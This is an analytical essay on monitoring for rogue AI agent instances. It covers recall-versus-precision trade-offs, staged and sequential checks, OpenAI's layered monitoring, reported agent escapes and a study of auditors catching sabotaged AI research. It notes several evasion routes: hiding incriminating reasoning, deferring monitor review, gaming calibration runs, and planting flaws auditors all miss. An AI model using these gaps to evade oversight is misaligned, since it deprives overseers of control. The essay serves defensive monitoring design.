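### What happens when operators copy the best catchers

If operators tested many variants of a defender, kept those with the highest recall, and made new variants of them, the defenders would meet Hendrycks's conditions for evolution.

Recall depends only on d − t, discrimination minus threshold, so lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises recall as much as improving discrimination by the same amount. Selecting defenders on recall therefore doesn't distinguish between the two, and the defenders selected will mostly have whichever advantage varies more among the candidates.

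Defenders' thresholds are likely to vary more than their ability to tell rogue instances from normal ones, because thresholds are so easy to change. An engineer can lower a threshold by editing one number or by adding "when in doubt, flag it" to a prompt. Making a defender better at telling the two apart may require a stronger model, better training examples or access to new evidence.

Suppose that the variants start with an average discrimination of 4 and a threshold that gives 80% recall. If discrimination and threshold vary independently, and thresholds have three times the standard deviation, their variance is nine times as large. About nine-tenths of the improvement in d − t then comes from lower thresholds and one-tenth from better discrimination. If operators keep selecting until recall reaches 99%, and each generation varies in the same way, the outcome depends heavily on that split:

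| Share of the gain from better discrimination | Final discrimination | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4.15 | about 34,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 4.74 | about 7,800 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 5.48 | about 790 | 11% |

Precision starts at 9%, so it falls sharply even if half of the gain in recall comes from better discrimination. Some of these defenders would have become better detectors, but a far smaller share of the alarms the operator sees would be true. For precision to stay at 9%, about 96% of the gain would have to come from better discrimination.

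If selection for recall continued past this point, it would produce a defender that flags every instance. That defender would have perfect recall, but it would raise 999,900 false alarms and its precision would be 0.01%, the same as the base rate.

Something close to this defender already exists. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested a Mistral language model as a judge of whether an agent had failed at its task. The model scored 660 runs on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave 640 runs a score of 100, including all 64 successful runs, and gave the other 20 a score of 0.

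The judge's recall works out to 97%. Its precision was 90%, but only because about 90% of the runs were failures. The paper's own combined detector, tested on a different set of runs, had a recall of 63%, so an operator choosing by recall would have kept the judge.

The paper also tried a finer score, the probability the model assigned to the answer "failed". This didn't help. The area under the ROC curve was 0.433, slightly worse than guessing. The judge probably did poorly because success depended on the final state of a database that it couldn't see. The paper tested only one model and one prompt, so the result doesn't show that language models make poor judges in general.

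### How much thresholds vary between real judges

Under the selection argument, choosing defenders for recall lowers their precision only if their thresholds vary a good deal. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) provide measurements in *Unknown Unknowns* that help check this. They studied "hidden intentions", meaning covert agendas in a chatbot's answers, such as promoting a product or pressing a political view. They prompted two small models to produce equal numbers of answers with and without such agendas, and asked ten language models to judge them.

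The table shows the results when judges were given only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates, using the equal-variance model for discrimination.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Discrimination | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma3-12B | 99% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1.6 | 0.01% |
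| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 48% | 1.5 | 0.02% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 91% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.02% |
| Magistral Medium | 90% | 44% | 1.4 | 0.02% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 82% | 22% | 1.7 | 0.04% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.04% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 77% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.04% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.15% |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.8 | 0.16% |

The ten judges' thresholds vary about three and a half times as much as their discrimination, measured by standard deviation. Someone choosing by recall would pick Gemma3-12B, which has the worst discrimination of the ten. The two judges with the lowest recall have the best discrimination and by far the highest precision.

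That reversal may be partly an artefact. If the two sets of scores have different spreads, the equal-variance model can make strict judges look better than they are. The error rates are also averages over ten kinds of manipulation. But the wide range of thresholds doesn't depend on these assumptions, since the judges flagged from 3% to 90% of harmless answers.

The models in the table are no longer current, but the study also tested the newer GPT-5.4, which had a recall of 73% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Srivastav and his co-authors conclude that greater capability didn't help, partly because GPT-5.4's F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4.1. This conclusion depends on their balanced test set. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, GPT-5.4's precision would be about 0.07%, nearly twice GPT-4.1's. Both figures are very low, but an operator who chose by F1 would pick GPT-4.1, the worse of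 the two for finding rare cases.

A change of prompt can have the same effect as a change of model. Srivastav and colleagues gave three judges the definitions of all ten kinds of manipulation instead of a general instruction. Recall and F1 rose for all three:

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% → 91% | 19% → 29% | 0.04% → 0.03% |
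| GPT-5.4 | 73% → 82% | 10% → 21% | 0.07% → 0.04% |
| o3 | 48% → 67% | 3% → 13% | 0.16% → 0.05% |

The study describes this as better detection, which is fair when half of the answers are manipulative. For a rare target it is worse, because false alarms grew faster than recall. An engineer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest recall could unintentionally lower the threshold this way.

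By contrast, when the prompt described only the type of manipulation under test, GPT-4.1's recall rose to 88% and its false-positive rate fell to 10%, so its discrimination improved. Telling a defender exactly what to look for may therefore help more than telling it to be vigilant, at least when the operator knows what kind of rogue to expect.

These results concern single chatbot answers, and rogue agents may be easier or harder to recognise. Some answers counted as false positives may also have been flagged correctly, since an answer without the intended agenda could contain a different one.

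### When the selection argument fails

The argument depends on the assumptions that defenders have different thresholds for raising an alarm, that operators don't count false alarms when choosing defenders, and that a defender loses nothing by raising a false alarm.

Operators can remove the variation by setting the thresholds themselves. The agent-failure paper does this for its own detector, which flags a run only if its score is higher than, say, 90% of the scores of runs known to have succeeded. If every competing defender had to flag the same share of harmless instances, a defender could win only by getting better at telling rogue instances from harmless ones. Operators would need to reset the thresholds regularly, because an agent's normal behaviour changes. A defender that recognised the calibration runs could also give them low scores, which would lower its threshold and let it flag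 freely everywhere else.

Scoring defenders on false alarms improves their precision only if the score gives false alarms enough weight. Many tests contain equal numbers of good and bad cases and report the share that a detector classifies correctly. A defender with a discrimination of 4 gets its highest score at the halfway threshold of 2. At that threshold, it catches about 98 of the running example's rogues but raises about 23,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.4%. The score weights the error rates of the two groups equally, and the example has 9,999 harmless instances for every rogue, so missing one rogue counts as much as raising 9,999 false alarms.

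If the score instead weighted a missed rogue and a false alarm equally, the same defender would score best by catching only about 38 rogues, with about 8 false alarms. How much each mistake should count depends on how much harm it does.

If false alarms hurt the defender or its owner, the pressure may even reverse, toward defenders that raise fewer alarms. The National Research Council found that US agencies set different thresholds for their polygraph tests, and that several, including the Department of Energy, seemed to use "friendly" ones that few employees failed. An agency that fails a loyal scientist has to investigate and may lose the scientist, whereas it may never learn about a spy who passed. The council's evidence about thresholds was anecdotal. It thought a friendly test might still deter some spies, but warned that the test would catch few of those who didn't confess.

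The argument that selecting defenders for recall lowers their precision applies best to tests with planted rogues, where recall is easy to measure. In everyday use, nobody has a list of rogues to measure recall against, but customers complain about every agent that stops working. An AI company that chose defenders by those complaints would favour high thresholds and might end up with defenders that catch almost nothing, and nobody would notice until a missed rogue caused damage.

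### How the immune system screens its detectors

The immune system is a defender that evolved under strong pressure to avoid both kinds of mistake, because missing an infection or attacking healthy tissue can kill the body.

The immune system begins by testing its detectors for false alarms. T cells, a type of white blood cell, have receptors that the body assembles largely at random, so some react to the body's own healthy cells. Young T cells go through two tests in the thymus, an organ in the chest. Positive selection removes cells whose receptors can't usefully recognise anything, and negative selection removes those that react too strongly to the body's own molecules.

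*Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* (Yates, 2014) reviews estimates that at most 5% of the T cells that reach this stage survive both tests. Positive selection removes 75% to 80%. Most estimates of how many remaining cells survive negative selection are between 20% and 50%, although one is as high as 90% for one type of T cell. This screening in the thymus would kill a T cell that reacted to everything, even though such a cell would have perfect recall.

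Biologists still disagree about some of the details. *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, a review of the field, notes that researchers can measure cell death in the thymus but have struggled to link it to the removal of particular self-reactive cells.

The thymus's test is also incomplete. *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* (Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues, 2020) reports that each T cell meets at most about a tenth of the body's own protein fragments there, and that many self-reactive cells reach the bloodstream. An AI company has much the same problem, since it can test a defender on only a small sample of the harmless work that agents do.

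Wortel and her co-authors used a computer model to study whether a partial test could still teach the system to tolerate fragments it had never encountered. They first tried this with language, generating detectors that reacted to six-letter strings and deleting every detector that reacted to a string in a sample of English. The remaining detectors reacted more to strings from Xhosa, a South African language, than to English strings, even those that were not in the sample.

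Protein fragments were much harder to tell apart. Most HIV fragments resembled human fragments more than they resembled other HIV fragments, so testing detectors on a random sample of human fragments helped only slightly. A chosen sample worked much better because it had less duplication. A random sample contains many near-duplicates that eliminate the same detectors, and it misses unusual fragments.

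This result comes from a model, and real T cells may not work this way. But it suggests that testing a defender on a thousand varied harmless tasks, including odd ones, could reveal more about its false alarms than testing it on many thousands of routine ones.

Screening too strictly can also leave some threats undetected. Wortel and colleagues note that if negative selection removes too many T cells, it leaves "holes", pathogens that no remaining T cell can detect. A reader commenting in The Evolution and Medicine Review adds that microbes can evolve towards these holes step by step, by coming to resemble the body's own molecules. The reader argues that the body therefore needs extra T cells tuned to molecules slightly different from its own. Similarly, if operators reject every defender that flags security testers, a rogue instance that acts like a security tester may go undetected.

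Evolution also acts on how readily the whole immune system responds. The same publication summarises a 2017 model in which Metcalf, Tate and Graham used signal detection theory to work out what level of sensitivity (their word for recall) natural selection should favour. In the model, the best sensitivity rises when infections are deadlier and falls when attacks on the body's own tissue are deadlier.

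*Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences* (Metcalf and Graham, 2018) models two added risks of death, one from an undetected infection and one from an immune response without an infection. A curve like the ROC curve links the two errors, so higher sensitivity always means more mistaken attacks. The model favours high sensitivity where infection is common and mistaken attacks are relatively mild, and low sensitivity where infection is rare and mistaken attacks are dangerous.

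This kind of selection can raise or lower thresholds, unlike selection for recall, which can only lower them, because the same body is harmed by both misses and false alarms. By contrast, when an AI defender wrongly shuts down an instance, it may harm a customer whom the people choosing the defender never hear from.

The comparison with immune systems has limits. In one of their main examples in *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history*, Downie, Mayer and colleagues (2021) set the risk of infection at 60% before maturity and 20% afterwards. A defender looking for one rogue in 10,000 has a far rarer target, so a sensitivity that suits an animal would probably be much too high for the defender. Downie and colleagues also found that moving the same risks to a different stage of life could reverse which animals should have the more sensitive immune systems, so no single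 threshold is best even among animals.

### Scoring rules for defenders

A good scoring rule should reward a defender for telling rogue instances from harmless ones, not for lowering its threshold. The simplest such rule compares recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester sets each defender's threshold so that it flags, say, 1 in 1,000 harmless instances, then counts the planted rogues it catches. This requires defenders to give graded scores. The ten judges of hidden intentions answered only yes or no, so each gave a single point on its ROC curve.

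A tester can also report precision at a stated base rate. The table shows the agent-failure paper's combined detector at the threshold described earlier, a stricter one and a looser one. The last column is calculated for a 1% failure rate, instead of the 87% in the test set.

| Good runs flagged | Recall | F1 on the test set | Precision on the test set | Precision if 1% of runs fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
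| 5% | 58% | 0.73 | 99% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.77 | 98% | 6% |
| 20% | 71% | 0.82 | 96% | 3% |

On the test set, the loosest threshold has the best recall and F1, with only slightly lower precision. But when failures are rare, its precision is only a third of the strictest threshold's.

However, precision alone is a poor target. In the running example, a defender with a discrimination of 4 could reach a precision of about 97% by flagging only the most blatant cases, but it would catch 20 of the 100 rogues. The tester therefore has to hold the rate of one kind of error constant and compare defenders on the other.

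For an operator, the most practical limit may be the number of alerts that reviewers can handle. Each defender ranks all the instances by suspicion, and reviewers examine the top of the list. In the running example, defenders would catch these numbers of rogues:

| Discrimination | Rogues in the top 100 | Rogues in the top 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 22 | 46 |
| 4 | 54 | 81 |
| 5 | 81 | 97 |

The operator has already fixed the length of the list, so a defender has to improve by ranking rogue instances nearer the top rather than by flagging more instances.

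A fixed limit on alerts causes trouble when the number of rogues changes suddenly. If 700 agents join an attack, as happened at Hugging Face, a limit of 100 alerts leaves at least 600 of them unflagged. The limit could rise automatically when unusually many instances score very high. Operators should also record the alerts they don't review, since an operator could use the limit to hide problems. The agent-failure paper also warns that a cheap monitor could help someone quietly drop failed runs instead of reporting them, and it advises keeping the stream of alerts in the audit trail.

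All of these rules depend on a realistic trial. If a trial contains only planted rogues, a defender that flags everything will score best. Adding routine harmless work will reveal that defender's false alarms, but may not reveal those of a defender that flags every security test or database deletion. Trials therefore also need hard negatives, which are harmless actions that look suspicious. They need a separate false-positive rate for these cases because the operator may not know how common they are in the real population.

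A trial of 1,000 ordinary harmless instances is enough to detect a defender whose threshold has been lowered too far. With a discrimination of 4, a defender set to 80% recall would flag about one of them, while one set to 99% would flag about 47. But 1,000 cases are far too few to confirm the very low false-positive rate that a population of a million requires.

The planted rogues need variety as well. Besides the language models, Srivastav and colleagues tested simpler classifiers trained on examples. For several of the ten kinds of manipulation, F1 fell below 0.15 when the manipulation appeared in a context missing from the training examples. A company that reuses the same planted rogues in every trial may choose defenders that recognise those rogues and little else. Using new rogues in each trial, preferably made by people who had no part in building the defenders, would make this less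 likely.

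## Checking an alarm again before acting on it

A later check can clear a harmless instance that the first check flagged, but a rogue that the first check missed may never be checked again. So it can make sense to set the first check to catch almost every rogue and rely on later checks to rule out the false alarms. This was the core of Taipale's defence of staged counterterrorism screening.

A defender with a discrimination of 4, set to 99% recall, wrongly flags about 47,000 of the million instances in the running example. That would be a terrible result if each flag led to a shutdown. If a second defender, equally good and with independent errors, then checks only the flagged instances at a threshold that gives 95% recall, 94 rogues and about 440 harmless instances remain flagged, a precision of 18%. A single check by either defender that caught the same 94 rogues would also flag about 7,200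 harmless instances, a precision of 1.3%.

The second defender examines only about 47,000 instances, so the operator can use a slower and more expensive check there. The operator can no longer do this if the first screen flags too many instances. At 99.9% recall, the first defender would send on about 181,000 harmless instances to catch roughly one more rogue.

### Two or three checks in a row

Suppose every instance that the usual detector flags in the running example goes to another check with the same 99% recall and 1% false-positive rate. Only instances that every check flags stay under suspicion. The table compares the results when the checks' errors are independent and when they overlap.

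| Checks failed | Rogues left | Harmless left, independent errors | Precision | Harmless left, overlapping errors | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 49.5% | 2,000 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% | 1,920 | 4.8% |

If their errors are independent, three mediocre checks together miss three of 100 rogue instances and wrongly flag only one of almost a million harmless ones. No single agent monitor described so far can do this.

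In the overlapping case, the second check wrongly flags 20% of the harmless instances that the first check flagged, instead of 1%. This would happen if about 1,920 of the 9,999 false alarms were hard negatives, which every check of this kind wrongly flags, and the rest were random errors. The second check removes nearly all the random errors, leaving almost none for the third to remove. Each further check misses about one more rogue without improving precision.

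Each independent flag multiplies the odds that an instance is rogue by 99, so the odds are 1 to 101 after one flag, about even after two, and 97 to 1 after three. If the second check wrongly flags 20% of the first check's false alarms, its flag multiplies the odds by only 0.99 / 0.20, or about 5, which brings them to about 1 to 20. The third flag then multiplies them by only 1.03, so it adds almost no evidence.

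### Why checks share mistakes

Running a deterministic detector twice on the same log gives the same answer both times, so the second flag adds no information. When two language models read the same log, the second model's flag may add little more. For example, if an operator ordered a security test and the log doesn't include the order, the test looks like an attack to both models.

A second check helps most when it uses evidence that the first one lacked. In the security test, asking the operator one question could establish whether the alarm was false. Knowing which add-on ran the command would help with the coding agents that Sophos caught decrypting browser passwords, whereas a second rule about password decryption would fire again.

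Operators should therefore measure the second check's false-positive rate on instances that the first check wrongly flagged. A rate measured on ordinary harmless work will usually be far too low. In the running example, an operator could take a few hundred of the first check's confirmed false alarms and see how many the second check clears. Even 100 cases would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 20%.

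The two checks can also miss the same rogues. If their misses are identical, the second check won't dismiss any rogue that the first flagged. But it also won't work as a backup, because it won't catch any rogue that the first missed.

### Deciding when to stop checking

Checking every flagged instance three times is arbitrary, because some look bad enough after two checks, while others give mixed results and deserve a fourth. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on wartime research for the US military, developed a better procedure in 1943 and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Inspectors used it on munitions, among other things, because each test might destroy a shell and they wanted to stop as soon as they had enough evidence.

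Wald's sequential test works like this for a defender:

1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. After each check, multiply the ratio by how much more likely that result is from a rogue instance than from a harmless one.
3. If the ratio reaches an upper limit, stop and treat the instance as rogue.
4. If it falls to a lower limit, stop and clear the instance.
5. Otherwise, check again.

The two limits follow approximately from the error rates that the operator will accept:

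**upper limit = (1 − miss rate) / false-positive rate**

**lower limit = miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)**

Suppose the operator will accept missing 1% of rogues and wrongly flagging one harmless instance in a million. The upper limit is then about 1,000,000 and the lower limit about 1/100. With the running example's detector, each flag multiplies the ratio by 99 and each clean result divides it by 99. Once flags outnumber clean results by three, the ratio is 970,299, which is close enough to the upper limit to count as reaching it. If the first result is clean, the instance is cleared immediately.

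With independent errors, Wald's test catches 99 rogues and wrongly flags one harmless instance. Requiring three flags in a row also wrongly flags one harmless instance but catches only 97 rogues, because a single clean result clears a rogue. In Wald's test, a clean result after a flag only returns the instance to where it started, and the defender checks it again. Testing the whole population takes about 1.02 million checks, since nearly every harmless instance passes its first check.

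The lower limit mostly determines how many rogues the test misses. If the operator required two more clean results than flags before clearing an instance, the test would catch practically all 100 rogues and still raise about one false alarm. But every instance would need at least two checks, and the total number of checks would double to about 2.04 million.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average. Their proof assumes that each check is independent and that the tester knows the likelihood ratios, so the test doesn't protect a defender from hard negatives. If a harmless instance fools every check in the same way, the ratio passes the upper limit just as it would for a rogue.

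Wald's test also assumes that an instance is either rogue throughout or harmless throughout. An agent that behaves well for an hour and then breaks out would have passed its check long before the breakout. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page dealt with a similar problem in factories. His method never lets the running ratio fall below 1, so a long clean record can't offset later evidence. But no instance is finally cleared, so false alarms accumulate. At the same upper limit, an instance checked 1,000 times would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and a population of a million such instances would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

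### What it costs to wait

Every additional check gives a rogue instance more time to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008), published in the INFORMS Journal on Computing, treats how long a security team should wait before acting on a signal as the main decision after an alarm, because most alarms are false but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

The paper calculates the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method that works out each decision by considering the decisions that could follow. The resulting policy is hard to use in many real settings, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, the myopic policy beat both the common practice of acting after a fixed number of alarms and a policy based on Bayes' rule. However, the intruders were simulated, and an AI agent could do its damage much faster than the hackers of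 2008.

An AI operator can pause a flagged instance while the next check runs, rather than leaving it running or shutting it down. In the running example, if the operator paused every flagged instance for ten minutes after the first check, harmless instances would lose about 1,670 hours of work in total. If it paused only those that also failed an independent second check, they would lose about 17 hours. Rogue instances would keep running during the second check, however, so this policy suits a fast second check and a slow third one.

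### OpenAI's layered monitoring

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 follows this staged design, with four automated layers and human responders at the end. NDTV Profit gives these details:

- Probes of a model's internal activity make up the first layer. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return.
- A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
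- If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier records, look up the purpose of an evaluation and run code in a closed environment.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the conversation with network logs, other system data and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI sends two kinds of work straight to the model reviewer, without checking them with the probes first. These are frontier reinforcement learning, which is the trial-and-error training of the most capable models, and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes the exception to the sensitivity of the probes. For this work, the more expensive review runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory.

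*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that, like OpenAI's, run low-compute probes before a language model. These systems look for users who misuse a model, however, and a user can't change the model's internal activity in the way that training might.

The four layers are only partly independent. The reviewer and the investigator both rely heavily on the agent's recorded reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. That omission could get a model past both layers. Network logs should be a better cross-check, because the agent doesn't write them and an unexplained connection shows up whatever the agent claims to be doing.

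Monitoring could make this problem worse. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. OpenAI has seen this happen, so it leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when the sample sets off a monitor.

A more basic shared failure occurs when records never reach the first layer, because later layers can't correct for that. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, Diario TI reports. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could put off its review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed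 most of the weaknesses and is still fixing one.

The published evidence for the newer version consists of two cases. OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before" they reached outside services.

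These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. The engineers had full knowledge of the attack when they strengthened the monitors, so the replay is a fairly easy test. It also measures only whether the system catches a known rogue, not how many harmless agents it would have flagged in the same 30 hours.

The second case was the live escape in September. According to OpenAI, a person began reviewing the monitors' 15-minute alert three minutes after it arrived. This is better evidence than the replay because the incident was new to the monitors, but it is a single success. Escapes that no monitor detected wouldn't appear in OpenAI's account.

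OpenAI has published no detection rates or false-positive rates for any layer, so outsiders cannot calculate the system's precision. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts active around the clock for all work, which suggests that precision is too low. Only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at night. Most other alerts reach people only during working hours, and alerts to responders are switched off for internal Codex traffic. The company is building a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would help when a responder is asleep, but it would also cause more false alarms to interrupt work.

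### What a random sample can find

OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the model reviewer. This can reveal misbehaviour that the probes miss, but only if the sample includes some of it.

Suppose the operator of the running example took such a sample once with a first screen of unknown recall, and that the reviewer recognised every rogue it saw. The sample would contain these numbers of missed rogues:

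| Recall of the first screen | Rogues missed | Average number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 80% | 20 | 1 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

The sample would usually expose a screen that misses half of the rogues, but it can't distinguish 99% recall from 90%, because the most likely result is the same for both. Sampling for longer helps if new rogues keep appearing. With 100 new rogues a week, a screen with 90% recall would miss 200 in 20 weeks, and about ten of those would be in the sample. But with only one new rogue a month, even a screen that missed half of them would miss only about six a year, and the sample would contain one roughly every three years.

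Sampling therefore finds common failures well but tends to miss rare ones. An operator who wants to know about rare and serious misbehaviour has to add planted cases or recorded incidents, as OpenAI does in its tests. Random traffic is still useful because it may contain something nobody thought to plant.

The chance of catching a particular rogue also depends on whether the operator samples whole instances or separate records. A rogue missed by the first screen has a 5% chance of a second look if the operator samples whole instances. If the operator samples records instead, and the rogue has left 20 incriminating ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a second look. Sampling records gives defenders no such advantage against a rogue that does its damage in a single step.

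Randomly checking unflagged instances adds false alarms. In the running example, 5% of the unflagged instances is about 49,500, nearly five times as many as the first screen flags. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless instances, it wrongly flags about 495 from the random sample and 100 from the first screen's alarms. Precision after the second check then falls from about 50% to about 14%.

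The operator can avoid this by keeping track of how each instance reached the reviewer. An instance that failed the first screen has odds of 1 to 101 of being rogue, while a sampled one has odds of about 1 to 990,000. Waking somebody over a sampled instance should therefore require stronger evidence. Wald's procedure accounts for this difference if the running ratio includes the result of the first screen.

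### People who rarely see a rogue

Staged systems usually rely on a person to recognise real cases at the last stage. Experiments on visual search suggest that this person may miss more of them when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task meant to resemble X-ray baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

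People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. They may also answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that misses of rare targets dropped sharply when volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggests that many had pressed the "nothing there" button out of habit. Wolfe and his colleagues later used harder pictures and found that volunteers still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

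Radiologists, like volunteers in laboratory studies, miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added breast X-rays with known diagnoses to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same X-rays in a set where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

Reading an agent's log is a different task from searching a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. They do suggest that people should review instances after a second automated check rather than after the first. In the running example, about 1% of the 10,098 instances that fail the first check are rogue, which matches the hardest condition in the 2005 experiment. If human reviewers missed 30% of those 99 rogues, they would find 69. A second independent check leaves 198 instances, about half of them rogue.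 If reviewers missed 7% of the 98 rogues in this smaller group, they would find 91. The second check loses one rogue, but reviewers could still find 22 more in total.

Planted cases are another remedy. Airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert, and Wolfe and his colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. An operator could add planted rogue cases to the reviewers' queue, as long as the reviewers learn soon afterwards which ones were planted and don't shut down anything real in the meantime.

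### How well people judge an agent's work

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer may be unable to tell harmful work from honest work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a human expert who played a misaligned AI researcher. The expert ran 10 AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a misleading conclusion.

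Twenty-five auditors then carried out 104 audits of individual projects. For each project, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full record of the research, two audits written by an AI system, and as much computing power as they wanted for their own experiments. They knew that about half of the projects were sabotaged.

The auditors' final estimates of the probability of sabotage had a median of 54% for the sabotaged projects and 40% for the honest ones. With a threshold of 50%, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.59, with an uncertainty range that included 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

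Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only 1.6% of such flags would be correct, which is barely better than picking projects at random. If auditors with these error rates rechecked the running example's 10,098 flagged instances, they would raise precision from about 1% to 1.5% but wrongly clear 45 of the 99 rogues. At 90 minutes per instance, this would take about 15,000 hours.

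That calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, which they probably wouldn't. Auditors who expected sabotage to be rare might demand more evidence before flagging a project, as people do in visual search, and so raise fewer false alarms but miss more sabotage. A stricter threshold couldn't make up for how poorly they distinguished sabotaged projects from the others.

Research sabotage is also unusually hard to recognise. Honest experiments contain mistakes and poor choices, so a flaw doesn't prove bad intent. By contrast, a responder checking whether an agent broke out of a closed environment can often look for a connection that shouldn't exist. The study's material came from one saboteur, who knew the honest results before starting. The authors also think auditors with more experience in AI safety might do significantly better.

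The study also measured how much auditors' mistakes overlap. The expert had planted 33 separate flaws, each covered by three to six audits. On average, an audit had a 17% chance of correctly explaining a given flaw. If the auditors' errors had been independent and all flaws equally hard, at least one auditor would have explained between 44% and 68% of the flaws, depending on the number of audits. In fact, at least one auditor explained 42%. Some flaws were easy for many auditors and others were missed by all of them, much like the hard negatives that survive every check.

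The best AI auditors, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, probably explained more flaws than the average person did, even though the models couldn't run experiments. People and models found some different flaws, so it was worth combining their reports. But even the combined reports didn't fully explain 13 of the 33 flaws.

A saboteur who can predict which attacks will fool the auditors can make their misses overlap more. After building each attack, the expert rated how easy it would be to catch. No human or AI auditor even partially explained any flaw in the two attacks rated hardest to catch. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the auditors were no less suspicious of those projects overall than of the others. Still, a calculation that treats each new reviewer as an independent chance of discovery could be badly wrong against an opponent who chooses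 when to act.

### Where to send scarce checks

Thorough checks use a lot of resources, so an operator has to decide how to divide them between instances that look suspicious and instances that don't. William Press, a computational scientist at the University of Texas, studied the equivalent question for airport security in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009). He assumed that screeners have a prior probability of guilt for each traveller and can't remember whom they have already checked.

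Press showed that checking people in proportion to suspicion is no better than choosing them at random. Suppose one of N people is guilty, person i is guilty with probability pᵢ, and each check falls on person i with probability qᵢ. If i is guilty, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so the overall average is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over everybody. That sum is N both when every qᵢ equals pᵢ and when every qᵢ equals 1/N. Under proportional checking, too many checks go to the same few innocent people, who keep looking suspicious however often they pass.

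The average is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so someone 100 times as suspicious as another person should get 10 times as many checks.

Under this rule, a flagged instance in the running example should get nearly 100 times as many checks as an unflagged one, because after the first screen it is about 9,700 times as likely to be rogue. There are also nearly 100 times as many unflagged instances, so each group should get about half of all checks. Finding a given rogue then takes about 40,000 checks on average, compared with 1,000,000 under either random or proportional checking.

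An AI operator can do better than this by keeping a list of the instances it has checked. If checks never err and instances never change, the operator should check each instance once, starting with the most suspicious, and would find a given rogue after about 10,000 checks on average. Press's rule becomes more relevant when a past check is weak evidence about the present, for example because agents restart under new identities or go rogue after passing.

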